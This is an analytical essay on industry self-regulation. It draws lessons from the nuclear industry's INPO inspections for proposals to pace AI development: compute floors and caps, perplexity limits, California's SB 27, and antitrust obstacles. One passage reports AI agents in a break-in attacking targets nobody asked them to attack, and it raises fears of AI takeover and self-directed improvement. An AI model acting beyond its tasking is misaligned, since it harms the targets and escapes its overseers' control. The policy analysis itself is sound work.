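In March 1979, a reactor core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. That December, the American nuclear industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to set standards and inspect every nuclear plant in the country. Its board consists mainly of the chief executives of the companies it inspects.

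*Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of the 2011 report by the US commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, describes how INPO worked at the time. A team of about 20 visited each of the 66 sites every two years. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on long-term loan from the industry, and the rest came from other companies just for that inspection. They spent two weeks at the plant and another three or four weeks on preparation and review. INPO paid its staff about as well as the industry did, so it could hire people who understood the plants.

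Inspectors grade each site from 1, the best, to 5, for problems serious enough to shut the site down. About 40 percent of sites received a 1, and none had received a 5 since the late 1980s. At a private meeting each year, INPO's president shows the chief executives every site's grade, and any executive whose plant has a 4 must explain it there.

In *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994), a study of the nuclear industry after Three Mile Island, one chief executive recalls that colleagues with top grades puffed up with pride, while those with fours and fives grew uneasy (quoted in Taylor and Wolak, *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk*, 2012). He called it "management by embarrassment". This pressure seems to work. *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (Claims Journal, 2010) quotes the chairman of one power company, who said he always knew what was happening at its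 nuclear plant but was less sure about two of its coal units.

INPO keeps its findings from the public. It originally sent its reports to the whole industry, but executives worried about the consequences, and Rees found the wording carefully restrained. INPO then began giving each report only to the plant's owner. INPO's chief executive, James Ellis, said this led to franker discussions. INPO still shares the grades with all the industry's chief executives and tells the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission about serious problems.

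A bad grade also costs money, because the mutual company that insures the plants' property sees the grades and charges highly rated sites less. An owner that left INPO would have to show the insurer that it had equivalent oversight, and could lose its cover. The Price-Anderson Act, a federal law, also requires owners to help pay for the harm that another owner's accident does to the public. Synapse Energy Economics' *Financial Insecurity* put this shared cover at $9.3 billion, or roughly $90 million for each of about 100 reactors. Rees's book takes its title from a chief executive who told his peers that each plant's licence holder was "a hostage of every other licensee".

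Embarrassment did not always make plant owners fix problems. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where some workers were asleep on the job. The problems continued despite further inspections and stern letters. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission eventually ordered the plant to shut down, and an INPO panel condemned the owner's plan for restarting it. Several top executives lost their jobs in 1988, more than three years after the first warnings. INPO's criticism mattered so much partly because the plant could not reopen without the regulator's consent.

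In the early 1970s American reactors produced less than half the electricity they could have produced by running all the time, but by 2010 they produced about 91 percent. Taylor and Wolak also cite research showing that unplanned shutdowns became rarer after 1979, with the largest improvement at the plants that had been most at risk. Either pressure on the worst performers or stricter regulation could explain this pattern.

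High output is an imperfect measure of safety, because an owner can raise output by running a plant that should be shut down. The absence of another major accident is also weaker evidence than it looks. About 100 reactors running for 30 years accumulate 3,000 reactor-years. If the risk were one major accident per 3,000 reactor-years, the chance of having none in that time would still be about 37 percent.

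INPO inspected every American plant, so researchers have no uninspected plants for comparison. Over the same years, the government changed its oversight, the industry standardised its procedures, the number of companies operating plants fell from 45 in 1995 to about 25, and new pricing rules rewarded owners for keeping reactors running. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), even INPO's representative gives the plants' staff most of the credit. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, has accused INPO of inspecting some plants too gently and has asked whether it can be impartial when the industry pays for it.

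Like nuclear companies, AI developers are few and depend on scarce experts. But nuclear companies risked little by letting engineers from other companies inspect their plants, because regulators set many of their prices and their technology was fairly uniform. An engineer from a rival AI developer could copy a valuable training method, so the inspectors would have to come from outside the industry.

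Developers also share less of the damage from one another's accidents. They have no common insurance pool, and California sued only OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. Taylor and Wolak argue that the nuclear industry polices itself because the public could replace it with other sources of electricity after an accident. Banks have less reason to police themselves, because governments consider finance essential. If governments come to consider AI essential too, a disaster at one developer may not threaten the others enough to make them police one another.

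### Which combination worked

| | UN military budget reports | Responsible Care before 2005 | Responsible Care from 2005 | INPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | No official inspector; researchers compare the figures | The company, with some peer review from 1996 | Accredited outside auditors | INPO's staff and engineers from other companies, alongside a federal regulator |
| What is public | The figures | The code and who has joined; a separate law covers emissions | Also some environmental data | Neither grades nor reports |
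| What a failing member loses | Nothing | Membership, in theory | Its certificate and, in theory, membership | Its standing among peers, cheap insurance and, in serious cases, permission to operate |
| Do members share the damage? | Not through the reports | Partly, through the industry's reputation | Partly, through the industry's reputation | Yes, through shared liability and the threat to the whole industry |
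| Result | No agreed cuts | No faster fall in emissions | No clear further effect | Large improvements with several possible causes |

The evidence favours expert inspection, grades that rivals can see, and a regulator or insurer that can penalise a bad grade. It also suggests that detailed findings can stay confidential, as long as someone with power over the company reads them. This matches Andrew King's conclusion in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*. King, who co-wrote the Responsible Care study, finds that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, and on clear and impartial checks. For AI developers, the nearest equivalent would be embedded evaluators who graded every company on the same scale and showed the grades to all the chief executives and a regulator.

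These three cases are weak support for such a design. INPO had skilled inspectors, real penalties and shared liability, and the other two programmes mostly lacked them, so we cannot tell from the comparison which of these mattered. INPO's members also competed less than AI developers do. The most informative evidence may be the 2005 change to Responsible Care, when the association added outside auditors but barely changed the penalties. This had no clear effect, which suggests that outside checks achieve little if a company loses nothing by failing them, although the auditors might have achieved more by measuring emissions instead of assessing management systems.

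## From disclosed figures to a common standard

Verified figures let developers compare their safety efforts, but they do not oblige anyone to do more. A binding standard requires several developers to accept the same rule and agree on the consequences of breaking it. As of early December 2026, no frontier developers appear to have done so. OpenAI and Anthropic both called for common limits that autumn but disagreed about what the limits should measure.

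### From reports to a floor

Suppose three developers of equal size, Alder, Birch and Cedar, each use 100 units of research compute a quarter. Alder and Birch let one auditor apply the same definition of safety research to the same quarter. The auditor reports that Alder used 9 units for safety and Birch used 4. Cedar, which used 2, refuses to report.

The reports may be enough to get Birch to do a little more, because job candidates and customers can now see that it does less than half as much as Alder. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes this kind of pressure. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few such messages, those companies become much more interested in the practice. This is a chief executive's account of his own company's influence, so it is weak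 evidence of the effect's strength.

Birch would use more compute for safety if it knew that Alder would too. Each could promise, "We will use 10 percent if you do." But neither would break its promise by waiting for the other to start, so both might wait indefinitely. They could avoid this deadlock by giving their promises to the auditor, who would announce a start date once both had signed.

A promise can also depend on too many companies. Suppose Birch promised 10 percent only if both its rivals did the same. Cedar's refusal would then release Birch, and Birch's inaction would release Alder. Graded promises are less fragile. Birch could offer 8 percent if Alder reaches 10, and 12 percent if Cedar also reaches 10. Alder could offer 10 percent if at least one rival reaches 8. Alder and Birch can then go ahead without Cedar, and Cedar knows that joining would make Birch do more.

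Lifland sorts pacing proposals partly by whether they depend on a condition and partly by what someone must verify to enforce them. These criteria are linked here because Alder can safely rely only on a condition the auditor can confirm.

After a year, Alder and Birch replace their promises with a floor of 10 percent for both. They also agree in advance how to respond to a breach:

| What the auditor finds | Agreed response |
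|---|---|
| A safety share between 9 and 10 percent | The developer makes up the missing hours the next quarter |
| A share below 9 percent | The developer also explains the shortfall in public, and its rival may drop to the same share until the developer has made it up |
| Hidden compute or false records | The auditor tells the regulator, and the agreement lapses for a year |

If Birch uses only 9.4 units one quarter, it must use 10.6 the next, while Alder carries on as before. A harsher response to a shortfall could end the agreement over an honest dispute about how to label a project. Hiding compute deserves the harshest response because it is hard to explain as a mistake and casts doubt on all of Birch's other figures.

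Cedar still gains a little by staying out. Gan assumes that the speed of capability research rises with the square root of its compute. Cedar has 98 units for capability research and its rivals have 90, so it moves about 4 percent faster and gains roughly two weeks a year. If a severe cap instead made Alder and Birch cut capability research from 66 to 15 percent of all their compute, they would move at less than half their former speed, and Cedar would gain more than six months in a year. A modest safety floor can therefore survive Cedar's refusal to join, but a severe cap probably could not.

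### Four quantities to agree on

The oldest well-known proposal concerns money and predates the detailed plans for auditing compute. As Gan recounts, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called in 2024 for companies and public funders to put at least a third of their AI research and development budgets into safety and ethical use. They argued that safety deserved funding comparable to that for capabilities. Such a share is hard to audit because safety and other work have some costs in common, and "ethical use" could cover a lot of ordinary product work.

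In August 2026, the AI Futures Project suggested that developers devote at least 70 percent of their compute to serving outside customers and 25 percent to published safety research, leaving 5 percent for capability research. The large customer share lets companies keep earning revenue while they slow down. It is also the easiest share to check, because customers have accounts and pay bills. A developer could still sell compute to a friendly start-up that did AI research and passed back the results, so the auditor would need to examine the largest customers. For the safety research, the auditor mainly checks that the developer has published the work.

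The AI Futures Project points out that any rule fixing a constant share gains most of its extra time early, when models are less capable. A slowdown is worth more later, when the risk is higher and models can do more of the safety research.

Dean and Larsen would instead cap capability research at 15 percent of compute and let each company decide how to use the rest. They estimate that this would give about a year of extra time. Gan's formula gives a similar estimate. Cutting capability research from 66 to 15 percent of compute would add about nine months if getting from automated coding to AI that outperforms top experts would otherwise take 18 months. Dean and Larsen think a year is most likely too little to prevent an AI takeover, so they want governments to use it to set up a more durable system. The cap is harder to check than a customer floor, because an audit could confirm a deep cut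 but not the exact percentage.

A fourth proposal, *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026), asks developers to promise to devote a quarter of their compute to safety once models score 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. That share is based on nuclear plants, where safety often accounts for at least 20 to 30 percent of capital costs.

The threshold comes from comparing the worst AI attack so far with the worst nuclear accident. ptd puts the damage at $3 to $6 billion for the attack, when the strongest public model scored 169, and at $700 billion for the accident. It takes about seven or eight doublings to get from the first figure to the second. If danger doubles with every 5 points, the threshold is 34 to 39 points above 169, or around 205.

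ptd calls the assumption about doubling heavily simplified and inaccurate, and the nuclear comparison is also loose, since it concerns the cost of building a plant and not of running one. The floor would arrive late, too. The AI Futures Project's model puts AI that outperforms top experts at about 210 points. But companies may find it easier to promise something that costs them nothing yet, and ptd hopes that a modest promise would set a precedent for stricter ones. To enforce it, an auditor would need to test unreleased models, because a developer could otherwise put off the floor by delaying a release. The auditor would also have to tell safety research from capability research.

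| Proposal | Most it allows for capability research | What an auditor must establish | How checkable |
|---|---|---|---|
| A third of research budgets for safety and ethical use | Two thirds of the budget | Which spending counts | Poorly, without common accounting rules |
| 70% of compute for customers, 25% for published safety work | 5% of compute | That the customers are real and the research is public | Fairly well |
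| A 15% cap on capability research | 15% of compute | That no other category hides capability research | Well enough to confirm a deep cut, but not the exact limit |
| 25% for safety from a score of 205 | 75% of compute | The scores of unreleased models, and which research is about safety | Poorly, unless auditors can test models inside the company |

Under the risk ceiling that the AI Futures Project considers ideal, outside assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing a catastrophe, and the government would set a maximum, such as 1 percent a month. Even then, three companies at that ceiling for 18 months would together have about a 42 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The ceiling is also the hardest of these rules to check, because compliance depends on the assessors' judgement.

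California legislators introduced a bill on 8 December that would make a cap compulsory. From April 2027, it would limit the share of compute that the largest developers use for frontier research, though it leaves the percentage blank (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Analyzing SB 27*). A state office could also set a minimum for safety from July 2027.

The bill does not require independent checks of developers' compute reports until October 2028, 18 months after the cap begins. It also lets each developer choose how to measure its computing operations. Lifland and colleagues, who advised one of the bill's sponsors, support the bill but consider its verification too weak and slow. They also warn that the bill exempts work on models trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations, so a developer might get around the cap by doing its research with smaller models.

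### Where extra safety compute should come from

A developer can choose what to give up to meet a safety floor. Gan models one developer that initially uses 50 percent of its compute for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent for serving customers. At full speed, the developer takes 18 months to go from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts. Some of the danger comes from time spent at each level of capability, and some comes from each increase in capability. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge that reduces all later danger.

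If the extra compute comes from customers, every new model arrives on time but customers get less service. If it comes from capability research, there is more time to build up safety knowledge before each new model, but customers wait longer for better models and for the chips that will become available once capability research is finished. Taking the compute from customers sacrifices less if they would receive more than about 64 percent of all compute at that point. Otherwise, taking it from capability research sacrifices less.

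The answer also depends on how much compute capability research takes at the start. Even if customers could use every chip freed from research, research would be the cheaper source if it started with more than about 64 percent of compute. Gan calculates from Anthropic's accounts that at least 73 percent of its compute spending went to something other than paying customers, which favours taking the compute from research. But not all of that 73 percent was capability research, so the choice is closer than it first appears.

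In the main result, customers may lose services worth 11.5 percent of what they would have received over the 18 months, or about two months' worth. The developer takes the extra safety compute from customer services and uses more of it early, when what it learns can still reduce most of the later danger. This cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent or, in a less pessimistic version, from 25 to 14 percent. Cutting capability research as well would lower the probability by less than one additional percentage point.

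These probabilities depend heavily on the starting assumptions. Gan measures total danger by a quantity H, called cumulative hazard, from which the probability of catastrophe follows as

P = 1 − e^(−H).

| | At full speed | With extra safety compute | Fall in H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic version | 75% (H = 1.39) | 51% (H = 0.71) | 49% |
| Less pessimistic version | 25% (H = 0.29) | 14% (H = 0.15) | 48% |

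In the model, the policy thus removes about half of the danger, whatever the starting level. The 75 percent figure comes from an example the AI Futures Project gave to illustrate its risk ceiling.

The halving also depends on a judgement about how productive safety research is. In the same example, a risk ceiling lowers the probability of catastrophe to 40 percent. Gan treats this as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start and sets the productivity of safety research to match, so a year of ordinary safety work removes about 64 percent of all later danger. If safety research were less productive, extra compute would achieve less.

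More safety compute has a limited effect even under this assumption, because half of the ordinary learning needs no dedicated compute and the other half grows only with the square root of the safety share. Raising the share from 5 to nearly 15 percent speeds up learning by 36 percent. Gan also assumes that the regulator can see how the developer uses its compute and enforce the split, and that the developer has no aims of its own. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a companion paper on agreements between countries, uses the same starting numbers and states that they describe a scenario and are not estimates of catastrophe risk.

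### Amodei's two essays

In the September essay, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Second, a large group of AI agents in the Hugging Face break-in had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over a large share of the internet's computers.

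The essay proposes three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. First, every developer would host embedded evaluators, which Amodei considers the key to verifying any promise to slow down. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. He thinks that by 2026, an extra year or two of work on current models could greatly reduce the risk.

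In the November essay, Amodei proposes legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing. Anthropic has taken what Amodei calls first steps towards following these principles voluntarily. One of the ideas is a "waiting period", which Lifland and colleagues say is the same as SB 27's delay before a company may use a new model for its own AI research.

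Amodei still considers a complete stop infeasible and undesirable. This plan relies mostly on people inside the company checking how it works. In the same month, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on a number.

### The dispute over perplexity

A language model gives a probability to each possible next token. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Its perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. Lower values of both mean better prediction. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

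OpenAI measures its models' loss on internal code that it keeps out of training. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and models began solving open mathematical problems once the loss fell to about 0.76. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes Pachocki as expecting further transformative abilities at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70.

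Pachocki wants developers to commit to staying below a common limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they are better at understanding and monitoring AI. One possible milestone is a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Pachocki as saying that publishing the figures gives competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position, but that the need for shared safety measures is more urgent.

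Developers may not have long to agree on a common standard. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) finds that OpenAI's pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate but less than five months at the new one.

A limit based on perplexity would account for improvements in how efficiently a developer uses its chips, which a compute cap does not. It would also be easier to audit, because an auditor could measure perplexity by running one model on one set of text instead of classifying thousands of research jobs. The auditor would still have to make sure that the developer had no better model on undeclared chips.

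In a reply on 4 December, Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as a limit. One is that the companies' published figures are not comparable, because each company tests its models on its own code. The companies also divide text into tokens differently. If two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 120, but one splits it into 120 tokens and the other into 160, their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.75. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a simple comparison would make Anthropic's models look closer to any limit than they are.

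An auditor could make the losses comparable by keeping a secret set of text, running every company's models on it, and dividing each model's loss by the number of characters instead of tokens. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could fairly easily create a shared test set.

The more serious problem is that loss does not measure the capability that reinforcement learning adds. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o1 both have a loss of about 0.904, but The Rupture Brief reports that they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives o3, which had about the same loss, a score of 149. Kaplan warns that a limit on loss would push developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous.

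Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress would continue under a perplexity limit. Among reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, capability at a fixed perplexity rose 52 percent as fast as at the frontier of such models, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 35 to 75 percent. If the same were true of the leading developers, a limit could slow progress by about half at most, and perhaps by less, since companies would put more effort into the later stages. Ivanov is not sure that the result applies to those developers.

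Companies could also cheat. Larsen and colleagues point out that a very capable model that never used the letter Z would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text, because it would give some of the correct tokens a probability of zero. An auditor would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one, so they would need to read the training code and data. Unused training methods could also build up under the limit, as they could during a pause on training.

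Larsen and colleagues still support the perplexity limit as one part of a larger set of rules, if a reasonable third party judges compliance. According to The Rupture Brief, neither Pachocki's essay nor one by OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman names an outside verifier, while Kaplan suggests evaluators inside the companies. Combining the limit with a compute cap would probably work better than using either alone, because the cap would restrict reinforcement learning and the search for new methods, while the limit would cover efficiency gains.

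### Why agreeing may be illegal

Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are legally challenging and need government support. Competition law is a major reason. In the United States, the Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The European Union's equivalent, Article 101 of its founding treaty, lists agreements to limit technical development among those it prohibits, and a joint cap on capability research would be one.

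Exchanging plans is legally risky even without a cap. If Alder tells Birch that it won't start a large training run before June, Birch can delay its own next model without fear of losing customers, and buyers wait longer for both. Conditional promises raise the same concern, because a regulator could treat "we will if they do" as an agreement that the companies negotiated in public. A safety floor probably carries less legal risk than a cap, since it requires more of something useful. But it would be risky for Alder and Birch to agree to stop selling to Cedar until it joined, because that might count as an illegal boycott.

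A good cause doesn't guarantee an exemption from competition law. In 1978 professional engineers defended their rule against competing on price before the US Supreme Court, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The court held that they could not defend the rule by claiming that competition itself was harmful. Regulators also have reason to be suspicious of joint technical standards. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required.

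Developers can reduce the antitrust risk by having an auditor collect each company's records separately and publish only past figures. They can also ask the US Department of Justice beforehand whether it would challenge their plan, although a favourable answer would not stop a private lawsuit. European law exempts some agreements that promote technical progress, if consumers get a fair share of the benefit and the agreement restricts competition no more than necessary.

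Governments can offer stronger protection. Under the US Defense Production Act, companies that follow a voluntary agreement sponsored and supervised by the government have a defence against antitrust claims. Congress could write a similar exemption for AI safety, limited to named subjects and a fixed period. It could also impose the floor or cap by law, so that Alder and Birch would not need an agreement with each other.

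### Rules that suit the leaders, and rivals abroad

Companies that help write a rule can shape it to their advantage. OpenAI has proposed a measure it has tracked privately since at least 2019, and Anthropic wants governments to require embedded evaluators, which it already allows. A limit on loss per token would stop Anthropic sooner than OpenAI, even if the two were equally capable.

A cap on the share of compute that developers can use for capability research would protect the largest developer's lead. If one developer has 200 units of compute and another has 50, a 15 percent cap allows them 30 and 7.5 units, so the larger one keeps its fourfold advantage. A limit on capability would instead let the smaller developer catch up. Audits also favor larger developers, because they cost a small one more in proportion to its revenue.

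An independent body could write the definitions, and the rule could exempt small developers, as SB 27 does for those that spend less than $1 billion a year on frontier research. The AI Futures Project adds that a compute share applies equally to every frontier developer, so a government could not easily use it to punish a company it disliked. A government could more easily misuse a ceiling on estimated risk in this way. Larger companies would still have an advantage, but a regulator could reduce it by lowering the permitted share as a company's total compute grows.

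American law can make Cedar comply only if Cedar is an American company. If it is Chinese, Alder and Birch may fear that their restraint will just help it win. The AI Futures Project replies that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, because they would have weaker American models to learn from and less valuable methods to steal. This is plausible for a company that mostly copies, but less so for one that makes its own discoveries. Amodei would keep restrictions on chip exports to China while seeking agreements with its government.

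The size of a country's lead determines how long it can slow down alone. In the scenario in *Agreements Have a Clock*, the rival starts six months behind. If the leader ran at just under half speed and the rival at full speed, the rival would catch up in about a year. The AI Futures Project would therefore make its risk ceiling conditional, like Alder's promise. The United States would relax the ceiling if China sped up, and respond in kind if China adopted similar rules.
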